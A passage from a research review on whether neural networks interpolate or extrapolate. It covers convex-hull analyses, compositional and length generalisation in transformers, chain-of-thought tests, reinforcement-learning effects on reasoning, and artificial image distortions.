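A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. A point is outside the hull if it lies further in some direction than every training point. A new Gaussian sample typically lies about √n from the centre. Along the line from the centre to that sample, the training points follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each has roughly an e^(−n/2) chance of reaching as far as √n. It therefore takes about e^(n/2) training points for one to reach as far as the new sample in that direction. In 100 dimensions, that training point would have to be ten standard deviations from the centre along that line.

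The formula holds in the limit of large n, and it understates the number of training points needed in low dimensions. In 10 dimensions, each training point has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of reaching √10 under the bell curve, so 148 points would usually be too few.

Balestriero and colleagues state a similar theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, with a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d. They credit it to Bárány and Füredi (1988), but *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* gives that threshold for a different event, that every sample point is a corner of the hull. According to Bonnet and colleagues, the sample must have roughly d^((d+1)/2) points for a new point to fall inside the hull. In 100 dimensions that is about 10¹⁰¹ points, compared with 10¹³ under Balestriero and colleagues' formula. The mistake does not weaken their argument, because the correct threshold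 makes interpolation even rarer.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that interpolation is uncommon even for real images, which are not Gaussian and vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. They sampled points from a one-dimensional curve in a high-dimensional space. The number of samples needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. For photographs and handwritten digits, the share of test images inside the hull also fell exponentially as the researchers used more pixels from each image.

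Others had reached similar conclusions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the training set, but close to it.

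An ordinary test photograph and a pencil sketch are therefore both extrapolations for a model trained on photographs, although the model is much more likely to fail on the sketch. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises, and they call for geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that are better indicators.

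A small change in the definition reverses the result. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) replaces the convex hull with a box, so a model extrapolates only if at least one feature is larger or smaller than it ever was in training. Suppose a training set has a million points with 100 independent features. A new point has about a 2 in a million chance of falling outside the training range on a given feature, and about a 0.02% chance of doing so on at least one. The same point would almost certainly be outside the convex hull.

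### Hulls inside the network

Pixels may be the wrong coordinates for this test, because a network converts an image into a representation before classifying it. Balestriero and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the 512 numbers that an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 uses to represent each image. They randomly chose 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers and measured the share of test images inside the training hull.

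| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Even with a million ImageNet training images, almost no test image was inside their convex hull once the researchers used 30 of the 512 numbers representing each image. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation in a learned space of 64 dimensions.

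Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that these numbers are still the wrong coordinates. Suppose two artificial neurons respond to an object's position along a line, each most strongly at a different place. As the object moves, the pair of activities traces a curve. A new position halfway between two training positions is inside their hull on the line, but its pair of activities is off the straight segment that joins the two training pairs, and so outside their hull.

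To find the simpler space, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compressed the 128 activities in each network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reduce data to a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original classification accuracy. In these compressed spaces, the vast majority of test images were inside the training hull. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers, so by this measure the most accurate networks interpolated most.

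Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can create the appearance of interpolation. They took the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common methods. The resulting pictures lost this property, so the points looked like interpolations. This objection applies less to Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed spaces. The network could still classify images from them about as well as before, so the dimensions that the autoencoder discarded made little difference to the task.

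Both results can be correct because they describe different spaces. But Bonnasse-Gahot's networks separated only ten classes, and a foundation model that distinguishes thousands of objects probably needs more than eight dimensions. Even in the small networks, the share of test images inside the hull fell to about half when the compressed space had 16 dimensions.

### Outside the support

A distribution's support, the set of inputs that could come from it, differs from the convex hull of a finite sample. A new photograph from the same source is in the support by definition, but it is almost certainly outside the hull. The reverse can also happen. If a distribution produces only values between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, then 0 is outside its support but inside the hull of any sample with values from both ranges.

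Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how simple feedforward networks behave outside the range of their training data. The networks used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Xu and colleagues proved that along any line leading away from the origin, the predictions of a two-layer network approach a straight line. The difference from the limiting slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but in experiments with real networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with R² always above 0.99.

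Suppose a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1. If its predictions continue in a straight line beyond x = 1, with the curve's slope of 2 at that point, it will predict 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100. Networks in the experiments failed in this way on squares, square roots and cosines.

The networks extrapolated well when the true function was linear and the training data covered every direction from the origin. When the data left out some directions, for example because one feature was always positive, the networks often extrapolated even a linear function incorrectly. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason misleading correlations do harm. If camels appear only in deserts in the training data, the combination of a camel and grass is a missing direction.

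A network can also extrapolate a nonlinear function if its design or input supplies the nonlinear step. Xu and colleagues built the "take the minimum" step into graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. The networks then had only a linear part to learn, and they predicted shortest paths in graphs of unfamiliar sizes.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so it cannot increase in value the way a number can increase from 1 to 10. The inputs unfamiliar to the model are mostly new combinations of tokens and sequences longer than those in training.

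### New combinations of known parts

Knowing how each part behaves alone does not determine how the parts behave together. Suppose that researchers test two drugs separately, with doses x₁ and x₂, and find that the effect always equals the dose. Two of the formulas that fit these data are

y = x₁ + x₂ and y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

They agree whenever one dose is zero, but for one unit of each drug, the first gives 2 and the second gives 3. No amount of single-drug data can distinguish them without a further assumption.

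Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, identify assumptions that make the combined effect of drugs predictable. In their model, random variation enters before the nonlinear step that combines the drugs, and more of it always moves the outcome in the same direction. The spread of outcomes for single drugs therefore contains information about the nonlinear step. Their method predicted the effects of unseen drug combinations better than standard neural networks, though its guarantees hold only if the assumptions are true.

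Transformers can learn to combine parts in a way that works on unfamiliar data. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small networks to copy. Each 64-token sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice, and the network had to predict the second copy. The test on unfamiliar data used 25-token segments and made every token equally common, whereas in training some tokens were much more common than others.

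A network with one attention layer learned only which tokens were common. A network with two layers did the same at first, but after about 2,000 training steps its error on both tests fell abruptly because the layers had learned to work together. For example, if a sequence contains A, B, C and later A, B, the first layer passes each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, the second layer looks for a position that follows a B, finds C and predicts it. The component in the second layer is called an induction head. Because this procedure does not depend on what A, B and C are, it also worked for longer segments and different token frequencies.

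The network learned this procedure only when its training data were varied enough. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the network failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it memorised the segments. With more diverse data, it learned a rule that also worked outside the training data. The first explanation of robustness describes this kind of learning, although every token in the unfamiliar test had also appeared in training.

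Pretrained language models also rely on induction heads for unfamiliar prompts. In one test, a prompt listed objects with their categories, such as sport or plant, and the model had to categorise another object. Song and colleagues replaced the category names with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to work out what each symbol meant. Removing 50 induction heads reduced accuracy on the prompts with symbols far more than removing 50 random heads did, but barely changed accuracy on the ordinary prompts. The models may have answered those from memorised facts.

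On school mathematics problems, however, accuracy depended on these heads even for the standard versions. Removing 250 induction heads from Llama2-70B lowered its accuracy from 59% to 1% on the standard versions, and from 87% to 10% on versions with random numbers and with symbols in place of names. Removing 250 random heads lowered accuracy only to 50% and 76%, respectively. Copying intermediate results into later steps is probably useful whether or not a problem is new.

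Two 2026 papers suggest limits to this kind of generalisation in language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models did worse on unseen chains of three or four steps after the researchers removed one kind of step from this training. Adding that step back within shorter chains largely restored performance. The paper concludes that models need to see steps combined in training, as well as know them individually. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic operations with one-dimensional data and tested them on building data structures for two-dimensional points. The training transferred only weakly to these tasks, which required some new operations.

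CLIP was similarly uneven, coping with new pairs of familiar objects but rarely with new objects in the quickdraw style.

### Longer versions of a known procedure

Transformers trained only to add short numbers often cannot add longer ones, but they can acquire the ability from related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse order. The models failed on longer numbers when trained on this task alone. The researchers then also trained them on two simpler tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. The models could now add longer numbers, often up to about the same length as in the simpler tasks.

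The same transfer occurred with copying text and finding paths through mazes. Long inputs alone were not enough, since addition did not improve beyond 16 digits when the second task was only to copy the first of two long numbers. Transfer also varied noticeably between models trained on identical data from different random starting weights. In the addition experiments, it worked best when the maximum lengths of the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other.

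Ordinary pretraining can take the place of the second task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, saved at different stages of its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model could hardly do the reversed additions, and it had never seen the symbols used in the maze task. Versions with more pretraining generalised better to long additions and large mazes.

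These results partly support each of the two explanations of robustness. The model had never seen a long addition, so it extrapolated on that task. But it had seen inputs of that length in a related task with similar steps, and the length of those inputs roughly limited how far it could extrapolate. Cai and colleagues found that transfer was stronger when the two tasks used the same attention heads, which suggests that the model reused a procedure.

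### A statistical theory of extrapolation

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define extrapolation by asking whether the training data determine the answer. Consider all the models in some class that make identical predictions on every training prompt. If they disagree about a new prompt, the training data cannot settle which is right, just as the single-drug data could not settle the effect of both drugs. The extrapolation uncertainty of a class P at distance δ is

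U(δ) = sup TV(P₁(· | x′), P₂(· | x′))

Here x′ ranges over all prompts within a distance δ of some training prompt, and P₁ and P₂ range over all pairs of models in the class that agree on the training prompts. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of next tokens, and it runs from 0 to 1. Cen and colleagues call a class extrapolable if U(δ) is 0 for every δ.

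They propose to reduce this uncertainty by randomly altering each prompt, for example by inserting synonyms, both in training and in use. Predictions for neighbouring prompts then become averages over overlapping sets of altered prompts, so they cannot differ much. If the alteration replaces each token with a random one with probability β, and distance is the number of tokens that differ, then

U(δ) ≤ 2(1 − β)δ

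If β = 0.9 and a prompt differs from a training prompt by one token, the uncertainty is at most 0.2, however badly the original class extrapolates. By another theorem, the uncertainty is zero if every new prompt has the same distribution of altered versions as some training prompt.

These guarantees concern agreement between models, not accuracy. With β = 0.9, the model loses about nine-tenths of the prompt's original tokens. A class of models that ignored the prompt would have no extrapolation uncertainty, but it would be useless. The condition in the second theorem has the same weakness, because the model must give "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Norway is" the same prediction if they have the same altered versions.

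The experiments used milder alterations. Cen and colleagues trained small language models on Wikipedia text and measured how closely their writing resembled human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with 125 million parameters, the method raised the score from 0.83 to 0.90 on similar Wikipedia text, from 0.44 to 0.56 on general web text and from 0.11 to 0.13 on stories. The method also helped on familiar text, then, and the model remained poor at stories. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (2026) describes a follow-up method that learns which alterations to make, because fixed ones don't depend on context, and reports more stable results.

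### Chollet, Marcus and LeCun

The best-known public disagreement about interpolation is partly about terminology. In the convex-hull paper, Yann LeCun and his co-authors call it a misconception that modern networks succeed because they interpolate. François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have described such networks as essentially curve-fitting. As Bonnasse-Gahot summarises their work, Marcus argued in 2018 that networks need very large training sets and generalise far less well than people do. In his 2021 textbook, Chollet calls what networks do "local generalization", meaning they handle new inputs close to their training data but get worse as inputs move further away.

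LeCun's result and Chollet's description are compatible, because a new photograph can be outside the hull and still be close to many training photographs, as the CIFAR-10 test images are. The result shows that networks can succeed outside the hull, but not that they can succeed far from their training data. It also does not address Marcus's comparison with people. Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with Chollet and Marcus, but based on evidence from small image classifiers.

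Song and colleagues' copying network is a better test of whether networks can do more than fit curves. The network learned a rule and applied it to segments longer than any in training. This counts against the broadest version of the sceptical view, though the increase in length was modest, from 19 tokens to 25.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the interpolation debate as a substitute for a harder one about whether networks understand anything. On this account, a system understands part of the world to the extent that it has a compact internal model of the real regularities in that part and can use the model to make reliable predictions. A network made of flat pieces can meet this standard, so a curve-fitter can still understand. Freeborn argues that networks often do, but that their understanding is "fractured" into many locally reliable fragments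 instead of a few general principles. That would explain why a model can apply a rule correctly in one setting and fail in another that a person would see as similar.

### Is distance a better guide to failure?

In the 16-dimensional compressed space, where about half of the test images were inside the hull, Bonnasse-Gahot used each image's hull membership and its distance from the nearest training image to predict whether the network would classify it correctly. Distance contributed most of the predictive power, while hull membership helped only in some experiments. Images far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, and images just outside it were usually classified correctly.

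*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had noted that this can happen because a hull can contain large regions with hardly any data. A yes-or-no test for being inside the hull also discards information. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) replaces it with a graded measure calculated from the network's learned features. This measure can flag an input as unfamiliar even when it lies between training inputs.

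The evidence that distance from the training data predicts accuracy is weaker for foundation models, since similarity to the pretraining images only weakly predicted the accuracy of fine-tuned CLIP models. Distance also depends on which representation researchers use to measure it.

Distance from the training data can be a misleading predictor of failure when a model has learned a rule. After training, Song and colleagues' two-layer network made fewer errors on unfamiliar sequences than on familiar ones, because the unfamiliar sequences had longer repeated segments, which give more evidence of what comes next. An AI system's proof of an open mathematical problem is harder to classify as interpolation or extrapolation, since the result may be unlike anything in the training data while each step applies a known method. For tasks like these, whether the model has learned the necessary operations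 and been trained to combine them may predict failure better than distance does.

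## Does step-by-step reasoning carry over to unfamiliar problems?

Language models can often solve a new problem by combining steps they have learned, but they don't do so reliably. Small models trained on a few combinations of operations failed on other combinations, and some models with high scores on competition mathematics failed on versions of an elementary-school problem. Reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning to longer problems if the model already knows the basic steps and sometimes solves problems slightly longer than those it has practised.

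In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these steps mostly imitate patterns in the training data and fail when a problem departs from those patterns.

### Rotating and shifting letters

Zhao and colleagues built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy so that they would know exactly what each model had been trained on. Each problem has a string of letters and a list of operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. A shift moves the first letter to the end. The model receives the string and a symbol for each operation, and must write the intermediate result and then the answer. For "rotate, then shift", it should turn APPLE into NCCYR and then into CCYRN.

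Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on some combinations of two operations, then tested them on those combinations and on new ones. The models got both the intermediate step and the answer right 100% of the time on combinations from training, 0.01% of the time on new combinations of familiar operations, and never when one or both operations were new.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
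|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift twice | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate twice | Rotate twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, then shift | Shift, then rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, then rotate | Rotate, then shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models performed the first operation correctly and then applied the wrong one, copying the most similar combination from training. Their rare successes were coincidences. For example, rotating and shifting ANAN both give NANA, so the wrong operation produces the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which is about the success rate in the table. In the last two rows, the models applied the operations in the order they had learned. Their intermediate steps were therefore wrong, but their answers were right because rotation and shifting give the same result in either order.

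When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, reversing the string, the models did slightly better on some new combinations, completing 6.7% of chains of two shifts and 9.2% of chains of two reversals. But a model that had learned only "shift, then reverse" got nothing right on "reverse, then shift", where the order does affect the answer.

The 0% score on new operations is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has never seen the symbol for a shift cannot know what the symbol means. A person who had studied the same examples could also only guess. In the terms of Cen and colleagues' theory, the training data do not determine the answer.

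New combinations are a fairer test, because training had included each operation in both the first and the second position. The models did fail this test, but three combinations are very little variety to learn from. Song and colleagues' copying network also failed to learn a general rule until its training data were varied enough. The results on length also suggest that variety matters. Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the training length. They did better when the researchers grouped and cut the training text so that its length varied.

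The models could also generally handle a new combination after fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen data, which is about 70 examples if the strings had four letters. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. But a model that learns a combination for hundreds of thousands of strings from so few examples must be reusing much of what it already knows, as CLIP did when it needed fewer drawings after training on more photographs.

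### An upper limit is not a prediction

Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. Suppose that the loss on any problem is between 0 and B, and that training uses n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected loss on test problems and R_train is the average loss on the training examples. Δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The last term allows for an unrepresentative training sample. (The proof treats the model as if someone had chosen it before drawing the sample, which is not true of a model trained on that sample.)

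The theorem gives an upper limit on a model's error, so a high limit doesn't mean that the model will do badly. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that B = 1, and suppose the model makes no mistakes in training. If the distributions do not overlap, the limit on the error rate is 200% plus the sampling term, which every model satisfies, including a perfect one. The limit reaches 100% when Δ is only 0.5. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss that cannot be negative, but without it the limit would still be at least 100% for distributions that do not overlap.

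Even in the letter experiments, this distance predicts little. In all four rows of the table, the training and test problems have no combination in common, so Δ is 1, yet the share of correct answers ranges from 0.01% to 100%. Song and colleagues' network is another counterexample, since it copied longer segments than any in training with fewer errors than it made on familiar ones.

A second theorem in the paper does predict failure. It scores each problem on its unfamiliar letters, operations and combinations, and shows that the chance of success falls exponentially once the score is high enough. However, the proof assumes that every unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. This assumption builds in the decline, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

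### From narrow models to pretrained ones

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and all of them failed in similar ways. This shows that a larger network does not make up for narrow data. The result is weak evidence about broad pretraining, which changes the data as well as the size. A model trained on millions of explanations, programs and worked examples has seen far more ways to combine steps than one trained on three pairs of letter operations.

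To test pretrained models, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of letter problems. Both scored 100% on combinations of operations they had seen in training. On new combinations of those operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. Both scored 0% on new operations. After training on problems with two operations, they also failed almost completely on problems with one or three.

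Pretraining did not prevent these models from failing, but before the test they had been fine-tuned on about 3 million examples, in 24,000 steps of 128 each. Fine-tuning can remove a pretrained model's robustness, as the image experiments showed, and it can also teach shortcuts. *Executable Counterfactuals (2025)* found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers, taught models a shallow way of inferring hidden facts from an outcome. On harder unfamiliar problems, the models often abandoned the proper procedure. The letter experiment shows that heavy training on a narrow task can leave a pretrained model with a narrow skill. A more direct test of pretraining would be to describe an unfamiliar rule in ordinary language and ask a model without such fine-tuning to apply it.

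### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-4 and three other models of the time. They took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each to create what they call "counterfactual tasks". One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine. For example, 14 + 27 is 41 in base 10 but 42 in base 9, because 4 + 7 makes one nine with two left over.

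The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it worked step by step, either with no examples in the prompt or with 16 worked ones.

| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 mostly interpreted the instruction correctly, since it gave the right next number in base 9 in 90% of cases. Its accuracy also fell on other tasks. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the researchers told it to count list positions from one instead of zero. When they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

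Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures specific to the usual rules. In support of this, all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are familiar from computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. GPT-4 also did better on altered tasks when it did better on the originals, so part of the skill carried over. The worked examples removed most of the gap in base 9, although the improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth example.

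Changing a rule can make a task harder as well as less familiar, and this complicates the comparisons. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that the web contains some base-9 arithmetic and rotated drawings, so truly new rules might have caused larger drops.

A dispute over letter puzzles shows why difficulty matters. In these puzzles, a model sees how one string of letters changes and must change another string in the same way. Language models did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet, and some researchers concluded that the models could solve only analogies similar to those in their training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models (2024)* argues that the models had trouble with counting positions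 in the shuffled alphabet, not with analogies in general.

Newer models have improved at unusual arithmetic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of steps before answering. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7, with 32 attempts at each problem. They solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four tasks, with an average of 40% of problems never solved.

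Many of the base-7 problems that the models failed at first were ones they could solve with more attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. But it never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Multiplying numbers that long takes many steps in any base, so these failures reflect both the unfamiliar base and the length of the calculation. The models were also small or medium-sized, and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

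Writing out steps can help a model solve many more problems. *Pencil Puzzle Bench (2026)* tested GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles at different levels of reasoning effort. The number of correct answers rose 81-fold between no reasoning and the highest level, which implies a rise from about one puzzle to about 81. More than a third of the requests at the highest level failed for technical reasons before the model returned an answer, so the result may understate its ability. The puzzles are not a clean test of unfamiliar problems, because the model may have seen many of the same types in training. But such a large gain is hard to explain if the steps only imitate the look of reasoning.

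### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models on the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, which states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because she is also his sister. If she has four brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters. The researchers made four versions with different small numbers. Every version requires the same reasoning and is equally hard, which avoids the difficulty of comparing an easy task with a harder one.

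Most of the conventional language models tested gave the right answer less than 40% of the time. The best, GPT-4o, averaged 59%. The same model could be right almost every time on one version of a problem and almost never on another. GPT-4, for example, went from near 0% to near 100% when only the numbers changed.

Other questions about the same family ruled out several simple explanations for the models' errors. The models could correctly answer three of these: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. They could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but did not reliably combine these steps to answer the original question.

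Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, solved nearly every version of it but did badly on a similar, still unpublished problem that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. The researchers suspected that Claude's training data included the original problem. They produced the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still failed the Alice and Bob problem. Leaked examples could therefore explain Claude's scores, but the experiment does not establish that they did.

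The researchers therefore tested reasoning models on other variants, including one that replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares accuracy on this variant, averaged over six versions, with accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
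| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Across the friends problem and two harder variants, most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters averaged between 30% and 60%, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20%. Training on reasoning helped a great deal with a problem that was probably new to the models, but most of the reasoning models' scores still varied widely between equivalent versions. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied only slightly, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI trained them on similar problems.

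These failures do not fit the idea that models do well near their training data and badly far from it, because a short question about siblings with numbers below eight is not unusual. As in the letter experiments, the models had the parts of the solution but did not always combine them, even though these models had broad pretraining. However, the evidence comes from only a few closely related problems, and the newest models in the study date from 2025. The original wording has been public for years, so a later model's high score on it would be hard to interpret without testing the model on new variants too.

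### When reinforcement learning extends reasoning

Many reasoning models owe part of their ability to reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. To separate the two, they often compare a model's accuracy on its first attempt with the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

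1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises the single-attempt rate to 60% makes the model far more useful but barely changes which problems it can solve in 128 attempts. A large increase in the number of problems solved within 128 attempts is better evidence of a new ability than a higher single-attempt rate.

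In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) applied this measure to models whose whole training history they controlled. They pretrained language models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem presents a chain of arithmetic operations as a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

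In the first experiment, the researchers pretrained models on problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt but not within 128 attempts, so the models only became more reliable. The pretrained model could occasionally solve problems of 11 to 14 operations, and reinforcement learning on these raised success within 128 attempts, both on that range and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. The pretrained model almost never solved those longer problems, and neither stage of training had included them. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not give the same benefit, in the latter case because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

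Zhang and colleagues think the studies disagree because they tested different kinds of tasks. Those that found no new abilities mostly used ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found large gains used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

A second experiment tested whether reasoning learned in one setting carries over to another. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in the first setting, but only two-operation problems, the simplest, in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models learned to reason in the second setting, even on problems with 20 operations, when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0% or 0.1%.

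Each explanation of robustness accounts for part of this result. The model needed some pretraining data from the new setting, but that data did not have to include long problems, because the model could apply what it had learned about long problems elsewhere. The 1% threshold may not apply to models trained on the web. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, and these small models were trained only on artificial word problems, so they had little else to draw on when the setting changed.

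Training between pretraining and reinforcement learning also affects how far reasoning extends. Zhang and colleagues gave some models an intermediate stage of ordinary training on problems of 11 to 14 operations. With the same total compute, this stage followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the longest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised first-attempt accuracy on those problems by 4% to 5%. Rewarding only the answer can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly, like the chains in the letter experiment that took the wrong intermediate step and still reached the right string.

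## How do models handle situations that their training data does not describe?

Recent models cope with some unfamiliar situations much better than the simplest version of the coverage explanation predicts. The best image classifiers matched or beat people at recognising objects under strange artificial distortions. In 2026 the strongest language models went from failing almost completely to scoring almost perfectly on games that come without instructions. It is hard to confirm that a test is new to a model, though, because nobody can inspect every item in a web-scale training set, and many developers keep theirs secret.

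To study how models handle unfamiliar situations, researchers construct inputs that are unlikely to exist elsewhere, or infer from a model's behavior that an input is unfamiliar. This inference can be wrong because models also fail on familiar inputs that are hard.

### Distortions too strange for the web

For years, the standard test of synthetic shifts was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and similar distortions to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were new to a model trained only on clean photographs. But *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching the web collection LAION-400M for the names of the distortions easily turned up similar images. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on plenty of blurred and noisy pictures.

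Li and colleagues designed six more artificial distortions and applied them, at five strengths, to ImageNet pictures of 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. They set the greatest strength so that either people or a medium-sized network could only guess, which gives about 6% accuracy. They then tested 58 vision models and 19 people. In each of the 11,400 human trials, a person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons.

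The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. The model column shows the highest score among the 18 models with full published results.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short, bent vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
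| Glitched | Shifts strips and colours sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers it with pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model, EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, but these came from different people, since each participant saw only two distortions. The models' advantage came mainly from the last three distortions, and on mosaics the best person beat every model in the table.

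#### How new are the distortions?

Li and colleagues supported their claim of novelty with a feature distance. They used a CLIP model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compared whole collections with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID):

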